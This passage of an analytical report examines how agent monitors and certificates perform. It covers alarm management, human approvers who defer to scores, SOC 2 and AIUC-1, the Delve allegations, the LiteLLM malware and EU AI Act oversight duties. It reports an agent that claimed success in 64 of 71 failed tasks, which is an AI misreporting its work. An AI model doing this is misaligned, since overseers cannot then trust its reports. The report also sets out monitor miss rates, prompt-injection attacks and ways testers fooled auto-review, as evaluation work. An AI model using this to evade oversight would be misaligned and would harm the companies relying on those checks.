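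Research on continuous monitoring has concentrated on the number of alarms. At Siemens, Alles and colleagues arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to a person in a suitable role. Jans and Hosseinpour (2019) warn in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* that floods of false alarms can incapacitate an audit department. In 2023, *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, an article from the IT auditors' association ISACA, still treated the problem as a barrier to adoption. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* that some companies gave up and went back to checking samples.

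Researchers have tried to solve this by ranking the exceptions, the transactions that the software flags as irregular. In one approach, auditors give each rule a suspicion score, so transactions that break serious rules rank highest. Svanberg and colleagues cite a test on real company data in which this worked better than picking exceptions at random. But auditors have to set the rules and scores in advance, and if the system also adjusts the scores as it learns, auditors find it increasingly hard to see why a case ranks highly.

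Svanberg and colleagues developed a system in which a model estimates the probability that each record is wrong, and auditors choose how high that probability must be before they investigate. The system also shows which features of a record raised the probability. The researchers developed it at Sweden's state pensions agency, using the records of 131,039 people. About 5% of the records had contained a wrong employment end date that somebody later corrected.

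This design moves an important choice, the threshold for flagging a case, from the programmer to the auditor. Many classification programs flag a case only if the probability of an error is at least 50%, which Svanberg and colleagues call "a critical mistake" when errors are rare. The best threshold depends on the cost of a review and the value of catching an error, and the pensions agency had no precise figures for either. Auditors using the software still have to judge how much a wrong pension record matters.

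The method also needs many known errors to learn from. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 of them and an error rate above 1%, and advise against the method below 0.5%. The company in the earlier example, whose agents take 10 harmful actions in every million, has a rate 500 times lower than 0.5%. It might use the method to find routine mistakes, such as invoices booked to the wrong department, but couldn't train it on its own serious incidents.

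Software that ranks cases for review can ease an overloaded auditor's workload, but it can also encourage the auditor to defer to it. An auditor who reads only the top 100 cases relies on the software to have put the right ones there. Studies that test how well a ranking sorts known errors don't measure whether auditors stop checking lower-ranked cases.

### Fewer weaknesses at companies that monitor

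*Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* (Masli, Peters and colleagues, 2010) provides the most favourable evidence on financial controls. It compares companies that had and hadn't adopted technology to monitor their internal controls during the first years of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. Adopters were less likely to report a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a large error could get into the company's accounts unnoticed. Audit fees and the time auditors needed were rising at many companies then, but rose less among adopters.

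These results make sense if the technology works. Software that tests a control every day can reveal a fault in time for the company to fix it before the year-end audit. The auditors then find fewer problems and can rely on more of the company's own testing.

But the companies chose whether to buy the technology, so well-run ones may be overrepresented among the buyers, as in Gartner's survey of governance platforms. Researchers can adjust for a company's size or the complexity of its business, but they can't easily measure how conscientious its managers are. If companies with poor controls were instead more likely to buy it, the comparison would understate the technology's benefit.

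The lower number of reported weaknesses is open to interpretation, because a weakness is reported only if somebody finds it and judges it serious. The drop is somewhat encouraging, since one might have expected monitoring software to uncover more weaknesses, at least at first. But orderly records may have reassured the auditors, as Power would suspect. Lower audit costs save the company money either way, but they don't show that it prevented more errors or fraud.

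A company with many subsidiaries could run a better test by introducing the software to them in random order. Auditors who don't know which subsidiaries already use it would count the errors in each one's accounts. The same method would work for agent monitoring if the company has enough separate teams that run similar agents.

### Templates, model judges and risk scores

Bamberger's problem is worse with a policy template for agents, because the template's programmer may never have seen the buyer's business. A vendor's template that holds every payment above R50,000 would stop the R96,000 invoice, but not a fraudulent one for R45,000 from the same supplier, which usually bills R12,000. At a construction company, the same template might hold half of all ordinary payments. The dashboard would show an active payment control in both cases.

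Many of the instructions that matter most for agents are hard to write as rules. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, gives "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is only partly specified and depends on context. An agent may also take different steps each time it does the same task, so a rule about one expected sequence won't cover the others. Only 14 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, which is a serious gap when a buyer may use the same template for years.

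A buyer who uses a language model to judge the agent's actions has less need to turn principles into rules. The buyer can write "flag any payment that looks unusual for this supplier", and the model can apply that instruction to a payment of R45,000 or R96,000.

The interpretation then takes place inside the model, where it is harder to inspect. Nobody can look up what the model counts as "unusual" the way someone with access to the settings can look up a R50,000 limit. Small changes to the instruction can also greatly change the model's judgments. Turan's model called almost twice as many actions safe in its "pragmatic" role as in its "cautious" one. A vendor could change the buyer's policy, without changing any visible rule, by rewriting the instruction or replacing the underlying model.

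A model judge also reads text written by other people. A fraudulent invoice might include a plausible note about an urgent bulk order, and the note could influence both the payment agent and the judge checking that agent. If both run on the same underlying model, they are more likely to make the same mistake. The judge's written explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant evidence, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may also lead the reviewer to stop looking.

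Companies often expect a human approver to make up for such mistakes. How much the approver adds depends on how often they simply follow the score. Suppose software flags a share s of frauds and the approver always stops those. Working independently, the approver would recognise a share h of the frauds that the software misses, but in a share d of cases accepts the low score without checking. The share of frauds stopped is then

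s + (1 − s) × h × (1 − d)

If the software flags 80% of frauds and an independent approver would recognise 70% of the rest, the results are as follows.

| How often the approver simply accepts a low score | Frauds stopped | Added by the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 14 percentage points |
| Half the time | 87% | 7 percentage points |
| 90% of the time | 81.4% | 1.4 percentage points |
| Always | 80% | Nothing |

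The log would show a human approval for every payment in all four cases. Frauds that deceive the software may also be harder than average for a person to recognise, in which case the calculation overstates how well the approver would detect them.

### When software judges better than people

A fair comparison is between the software and the people who would do the reviewing, at the speed they have to work. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked more than six times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers rejected. A company whose reviewers perform like those testers would gain far more from letting the software block such commands than from urging its staff to concentrate.

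Software has the clearest advantage when the company can agree on a simple standard in advance. Citigroup, for example, didn't need a trader to judge whether to sell $444 billion of shares. If an agent normally pays suppliers a few thousand rand, there is no good reason for it to send R50 million to a new account, and a block that the approver can't override will stop the payment at any hour. The company can have someone outside the team that runs the agent decide on exceptional payments.

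Another advantage is consistency, because a fixed rule treats similar cases alike, while two tired investigators may treat the same customer differently. But if the rule is wrong, it is wrong in every case, and a vendor's template can repeat the error at every company that uses it. An attacker who buys the same product can practise against it until a fraudulent payment gets through. However, a vendor that discovers the mistake can correct it everywhere with one update, which no training course for investigators can do.

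Delegating judgment to software is riskier when the company seldom finds out whether a judgment was right. Sweden's pensions agency could learn from thousands of corrected records. But when nobody reports a harm, such as a leaked customer list, the software's mistakes can persist and its low number of alerts can look like success.

Human judgment is most useful when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A buyer who ordered extra stock last week knows whether an invoice for R96,000 is genuine, and a clerk can phone the supplier on a number from an old contract. If the reviewer sees only the invoice, a score and an "approve" button, they have little to add. Asking them what they expected the supplier to charge before showing them the score would take longer, but it would give them a figure to compare with the invoice.

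## What certificates, audits and legal rules prove

A company that buys a monitoring product usually can't see how the vendor built it or how well it works, so it asks for outside proof. Vendors offer audit reports, certificates and favourable rankings. Most of these show whether the vendor runs its business in an orderly way, and they seldom measure how many harmful actions the product would catch.

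### Four common kinds of proof

| Proof | Who sets the test | Who pays | What the assessor examines | Does it measure detection of harmful behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The American accountants' institute, though vendors describe their own controls | The vendor | Controls over security and related matters | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | International standards committees | The vendor | How the vendor manages AI | No |
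| Analyst ranking | The research firm | Subscribers, including vendors | Questionnaires, demonstrations and customers' opinions | Rarely |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company that issues it | The vendor | Controls, plus the agent's response to test attacks | Only how the certified agent itself behaves under attack |

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

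This matters to a buyer because a monitoring vendor may hold logs full of the buyer's emails, invoices and bank details. A SOC 2 report can show that the vendor cuts off former employees' access to those logs, but it normally doesn't cover whether the product would flag the R96,000 invoice. An honest audit can also miss faults in the controls it tests. If a vendor forgets to remove access for 5% of departing employees and the auditor checks 25 departures at random, the chance that the sample includes none of those mistakes is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

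ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An accredited certification body checks the organisation against the standard. Security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers this management system, not the behaviour of agents. A certified vendor must have a process for evaluating its AI, but the standard doesn't set a minimum recall.

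Research firms such as Gartner rank vendors. Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, plots them by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Vendors don't pay to appear, but many are Gartner's clients, and they can buy the right to republish a flattering report. A buyer can learn from a ranking that a vendor is likely to stay in business and that customers like its support. Rankings are weaker evidence of how well a product detects problems, because customers seldom know what it missed. They are also hard to challenge in court. ZL Technologies, an email archiving company, sued Gartner in 2009 over its poor placement, and a federal court in California dismissed the case because it considered the rankings opinion.

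AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what an agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Its more than 50 controls cover risks such as prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. An outside firm audits the vendor's policies and controls. BSI, a British certification company, offers this service through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent itself and repeats them every quarter.

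Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to do these audits, says each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. If an agent resists all of 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, that is good evidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. But at that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also invent attacks that the test didn't include.

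The certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists controls that require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks. A payment agent could also resist every attempt to hijack it and still pay the R96,000 invoice, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction and the agent has permission to pay suppliers.

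AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This incentive applies only to the agents AIUC insures, and it weakens if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers. Still, an insurer learns which certified agents failed by paying claims, while a SOC 2 auditor may never find out.

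### The accusations against Delve

All of these certificates depend on an assessor doing the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, of selling certificates without that work being done. Delve used AI to prepare companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 (an information security standard) and other audits.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors, who approved them without proper checks. The post also alleged that Delve told customers they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements, and that its "US-based auditors" were Indian firms operating through American shell companies. *The Delve Scandal*, a post on the industry blog Captain Compliance, relays the claim that Delve used templates to produce nearly identical reports. DeepDelver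 is the pseudonym of a former customer, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026).

Delve denied the accusations the next day. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Delve said that it doesn't conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context.

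Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. One of Delve's founders described the split as "parting ways". Y Combinator may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but its decision to cut ties doesn't establish fraud.

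Delve's defence does not answer the central accusation. A company can truthfully say that it never signed an audit report even if it wrote the conclusions that an auditor signed. Templates are normal for security policies and for the standard wording of a SOC 2 report, so similar reports are weak evidence of fraud on their own. Finding the auditor's test results in a draft written before the customer supplied anything to test would be much stronger evidence.

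Delve's chief executive said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's digest of press reports. Delve offered customers free repeat audits and security tests, and removed auditing firms it considered substandard from its network. These steps suggest that some of the audits were poor, but they don't show that Delve fabricated evidence.

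Delve warned on its website that security-conscious buyers would want to know "whether your auditor actually tested controls or just reviewed screenshots". On the same page, Delve promised to validate evidence before auditors saw it. That can save an honest auditor time, but it also means the auditor sees only what the compliance company has selected, unless the auditor checks the customer's own systems.

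### Malware in LiteLLM

Days after the accusations, attackers compromised LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives developers a single connection to more than 100 AI models and tracks their spending. Such gateways can be useful for monitoring agents because the agents' requests to models pass through them, but they are also attractive targets because they often have access to the keys for those models.

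The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing new versions. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The malware searched users' machines for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Callum McMahon, a researcher, noticed the problem because a bug in the malware crashed his computer. His firm says it was the first to report it to PyPI.

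PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It took 1 hour and 19 minutes for someone to report them and another 1 hour and 12 minutes for PyPI to quarantine them. LiteLLM had put the exposure at only about 40 minutes. On 25 March, LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications obtained through Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026).

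The evidence doesn't support blaming the certificates for the attack. LiteLLM attributed the attack to storing long-lived release credentials where a compromised tool could read them, sharing one build environment too widely, and letting its systems fetch new versions of Trivy automatically. A thorough SOC 2 auditor might have questioned any of these practices. The AICPA's criteria also cover how a company manages its suppliers, so a report could have recorded a weakness there.

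But SOC 2 doesn't prescribe how a company must manage each software dependency, and another competent auditor might have accepted LiteLLM's practices. The report would also have covered an earlier period. Attackers published the malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March, five days before the attack reached LiteLLM, so the auditor could have assessed the risk of such an attack but could not have detected this one.

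PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users could have protected themselves more directly by locking in a specific version beforehand or telling the installer to ignore any version less than three days old. Either step would have avoided the malware, which was online for two and a half hours. A three-day delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities.

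The damage spread to companies that used LiteLLM. Intruders reportedly took several terabytes of data from Mercor, which recruits people to train AI systems, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing the company. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports at least four proposed class actions. One of the earliest suits names only Mercor as a defendant, according to ComplianceHub, but another also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI.

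The suit against Delve relies partly on the whistleblower's account, so it doesn't independently confirm that account. The people suing would also have to show that a better audit would have prevented their losses, which is difficult for the reasons above. LiteLLM has said it will seek new certificates with help from independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance software company.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

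A legal duty could demand more than a certificate does. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the three articles below. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

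The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They would usually include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that pays suppliers. However, the payment agent's owner already has a more general duty to help its staff understand AI.

The Act divides its main duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use can be both.

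| Article | Who must act | What it requires | What a monitoring product could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, on logging | Provider | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | Most or all of the logging |
| 14, on human oversight | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, watch it, override it and stop it | Displays, alerts and a stop button |
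| 26, on deployers | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system; the deployer monitors it, keeps its logs for at least six months, and reports serious risks and suspends use | Log storage and alerts, but not the people |

A product could therefore do much to satisfy Article 12, which covers what the system can record but doesn't require anyone to read the logs. Article 14 goes further by requiring the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively and remain aware of automation bias. But a provider could meet much of this requirement with a clear interface and a warning in the manual, even if the deployer's staff later dismiss every alert without reading it.

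Article 26 is the hardest to satisfy by buying software. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. An engineer who gets an alert about a biased hiring agent but can't suspend it lacks that authority, however good the software is. The deployer must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions require only a weekly look at a dashboard, the deployer may meet that duty while learning very little about the agent.

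None of the three articles sets a minimum recall or limits how many alerts one person may review. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who approves everything isn't providing effective oversight, but would have to prove it case by case. Much will depend on technical standards that European committees are still writing. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The duty will be meaningful if the standards require tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, but less so if they require only a written oversight plan, which compliance software could produce in minutes.

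Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, first published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, and to require a person's approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works despite automation bias. It therefore deals more directly than the EU Act with reviewers who approve everything, and it also applies to ordinary payment agents, but it is voluntary.

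### The case for certificates

Certificates can still improve security at companies that want them only to win customers. A start-up preparing for its first SOC 2 audit may have to list who can read customer data, close old accounts and require a second login step. Many start-ups would otherwise put off these steps, which help even if the auditor never tests whether the product detects anything.

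Certificates also help small vendors compete. A buyer with 200 suppliers can't inspect each one, and without certificates it might choose companies it has heard of. This help is limited because each vendor describes its own controls, so two clean SOC 2 reports may cover different things. It also depends on buyers being able to recognise a careful audit. If they can't, a vendor that pays for one will lose sales to a competitor that got the same certificate faster and more cheaply.

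A certificate also puts a claim in writing, and courts can punish false claims. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the suits show that a state can sue a company over its public statements about safety.

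This threat works best when the claim is specific. A court could find "Our product flags 90% of fraudulent payments in this test set" false, but "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" can be true even if the vendor's product flags none. The Grok suits also rely on consumer protection law, so a company that believes its monitoring vendor misled it would more likely have to sue over its contract or for fraud.

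The punishment may also fall on a company that was itself deceived, because a business that shows customers a fabricated certificate makes a false claim even if it believed the certificate was genuine. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from a security research firm, warns that liability for flawed certificates may rest with the companies that relied on them. Buyers therefore have a reason to read the auditor's tests before they accept a certificate, though a small company may not have anyone who can judge those tests.

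## How well agent monitors have performed

Certificates rarely measure detection, so a buyer who wants to know how many harmful actions a monitor catches has to look for direct tests. Most published tests cover the automatic permission checks built into coding agents. There appear to be no public, independent measurements of recall or false-positive rates for products that companies buy separately, such as LangSmith, Agent 365, Arthur and Credo AI.

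### Block rates and error rates

Vendors sometimes cite the number of blocked actions as proof that a monitor works. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer that uses auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code. Roughly 10% of the customer's coding sessions included a denial, which the article calls "evidence the classifier is doing real work".

A monitor's block rate can be the same whether its blocks are correct or mistaken. Suppose two monitors each check 1,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent, and each blocks 10. Both have a block rate of 1%, even if one stops all 10 frauds and the other blocks 10 legitimate payments and lets every fraud through.

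*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor the team built at Uber to check what users send to the company's AI agents and what the agents reply. The team tracks how often the monitor allows and blocks messages, but uses those rates only to find examples worth investigating. To calculate an error rate, the team needs messages for which the correct decision is known, or a sample that reviewers have judged independently. Agreement between a new version of the monitor and the old one isn't enough, because both may be wrong.

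On about 2,000 labelled messages, Uber's monitor approved 4.7% of those it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. When the team replaced the monitor's list of permitted requests with a general description of the agent, wrong approvals rose to 25%. But the labels came from the same list, so the test can't reveal mistakes in it. Uber also reports that in live use the monitor blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and lets through under 2% of those it should block, but doesn't give the number of cases. The monitor doesn't inspect what an agent does between the request and the reply, so it would not check a payment the agent made.

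OpenAI's best-known figure for auto-review, the equivalent check in its coding agent Codex, is also an approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent may work freely. Auto-review examines the other 720 and denies 7. OpenAI reasonably presents the approval rate of about 99% as a measure of usability, since it shows how rarely the check blocks an action. It doesn't show how many of the 7 denied actions or the 713 approved ones were harmful.

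### Error rates for Claude Code and Codex

The 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% miss rate given earlier for auto mode come from different data. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on the 52 real cases, in which an employee had denied the action or a later review had flagged it. The miss rate therefore leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them.

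Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 12% of these attacks before the company strengthened it and 7% afterward. Auto mode also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

OpenAI tested auto-review mainly on synthetic cases and doesn't state how many. Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The second figure falls to 90.2% if it includes attacks that delete or alter data, although OpenAI's researchers considered most of those misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead auto-review. Attackers can defeat many filters by adapting to them.

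Two groups of outside researchers got much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system full of other people's similarly named jobs. A language model compared each action with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch, and a person who checked 50 of the model's verdicts agreed with 44.

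*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused the requests in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Test | Product | Harmful and harmless cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Source of the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | Claude Code | 52 and 10,000 | 83% | 0.4% | Staff denials and later reviews for the harmful cases |
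| Anthropic, synthetic leaks | Claude Code | 1,000 and none | 94% | Not measured | Anthropic generated the leaks |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overreach | Codex | Not stated | 90% | Not measured | OpenAI generated the cases |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Code | 142 and 111 | 19% | 20% | Model judge with an answer key |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 24 and 52 | 46% | 37% | Answer key |
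| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 84 and 116 | 7% | 10% | Answer key |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 35 and 49 | 20% | 31% | Answer key |

The outside results don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI misreported anything. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is rare in ordinary work. Part of the gap also arises because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. It still missed 70% of the actions it did check.

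Codex's check performed particularly poorly, blocking 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was forbidden. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three products' checks could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. The samples are small, though, and the checks are inconsistent. When the researchers submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's check three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

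Most of the misses happened because the limit the agent broke had never been stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned that limit. The limit was also unstated for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions. When the researchers added a sentence stating it, the three products' miss rates on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False blocks fell too, from 42% to 2% in Claude Code's case.

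By Anthropic's own standard, auto mode should have blocked many of these actions even without the extra sentence. Anthropic instructs auto mode to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It gives the example of an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name.

Using a stronger model for the check didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the more detailed questions and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

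Outsiders can examine some products more easily than others. OpenAI has published the code for auto-review. Anthropic does not publish the code for auto mode or sell auto mode separately, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, could test it only inside Claude Code.

### What changed when the monitor was on

A few tests come closer to measuring oversight because they compare results with and without the monitor. Ji and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks with all permission checks off. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% with auto mode on. The difference is four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance. The clearest gain was in restarting faulty services, where safe completions rose from 44% to 59%.

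Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in web pages and other material that agents read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. In the same test, 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with auto-review.

Auto mode explains little of this, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models when it was off. For the OpenAI model, the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with auto-review. Codex had the worse score, but turning on its protection made far more difference. Some of that difference may be due to the sandbox.

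The attacks' designers had tuned them against an older Claude model. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose which mode to work in, so those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves, or the two groups may have differed in other ways.

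The largest improvement in any of these tests came from changing the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with the limits stated in the request, and the agents proposed no forbidden actions in any of the 384 runs. A company that tells its payment agent to "pay the outstanding invoices" might therefore gain more from specifying the suppliers and amounts than from buying a better monitor. However, these were well-behaved agents doing simple tasks, and clear instructions may not restrain an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

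### Research prototypes

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for signs that an agent is in difficulty. They gave an agent 361 tasks on a desktop computer, and it failed 71 of them according to the benchmark's scoring. The agent reported success in 64 of those failures, so a company can't rely on agents to report their own mistakes.

At each step, CURA combines six signals into a risk score, S. They include how much text the agent produces, how often it writes phrases such as "not working", and how unusual the changes on the screen are. The monitor then updates a running total:

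W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub> − 0.5)

Normal steps keep the total near zero, while a series of odd steps pushes it up. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers used only successful runs to set this threshold, so that they could be 95% confident that no more than a fixed share of successful runs would trigger a false alarm.

| False-alarm budget | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the end |
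|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

At the 10% budget, CURA flagged about 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, so roughly 60% of its alarms were correct. This percentage would be much lower for an agent that failed less than one time in five. In a stricter comparison, CURA caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%. Much of CURA's ability to catch failures therefore comes from detecting that a run has become wordy.

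The warnings come early enough to be useful. In new attempts at 70 of the failed tasks, CURA ran at the 20% budget and called in a stronger model whenever its alarm went off. This happened in 38 attempts, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when a stronger model planned all 70 tasks from the start. Some tasks would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway, and the researchers didn't test whether interrupting at random would have worked as well.

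CURA is weakest when an agent makes a quick, confident mistake. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in the browser, and none in document editing. Paying the R96,000 invoice would be this kind of mistake, since the agent would need only a few routine steps and have no reason to hesitate. CURA's threshold also depends on the agent's planning model. Switching to a stronger one tripled the false-alarm rate, so a buyer would need to recalibrate such a monitor after a model change.

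Simple rules can catch more, but they also stop more legitimate work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded agent runs through five generic rules. Each rule required approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, sending information outside the company or moving money. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in one benchmark and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in another, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The attacks were identified by the benchmarks' own labels.

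The recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type. The researchers note that a list of keywords would have done the same. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs, because honest customers also move money. Across the larger set, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful action in 52% of attacks, only at that action in 18%, and never in 30%. Since no agent was running, the replay can't show whether a blocked agent would have given up or found another route.

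More specific rules can avoid many of these false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when somebody changes a record after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. The study compared three guards on 1,600 harmless changes, using a separate program to inspect the resulting database. A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked all 1,600 actions, and one that reacted to any change in the relevant record blocked 80%. A guard that rechecked the specific conditions for safety blocked none.

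All three guards stopped every unsafe action covered by the researchers' listed conditions. For a payment agent, the precise guard would stop a payment if someone had changed the supplier's bank account, but not if someone had only updated the phone number. But it needs a complete list of conditions. When the researchers tested five more hazards that its conditions didn't mention, it missed all five.

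A monitor can also fail because the agent is too unreliable for particular mistakes to stand out. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. The monitors' findings looked the same whether or not the documents contained errors, because faults in how the agent's parts fitted together hid everything else. Finding those faults was still useful. The system also sent 97% of its findings to automatic tracking and only 243 to people. That saves people much of the reading, but fixed rules did the sorting, and the experiment didn't establish that the other 97% were safe to ignore.

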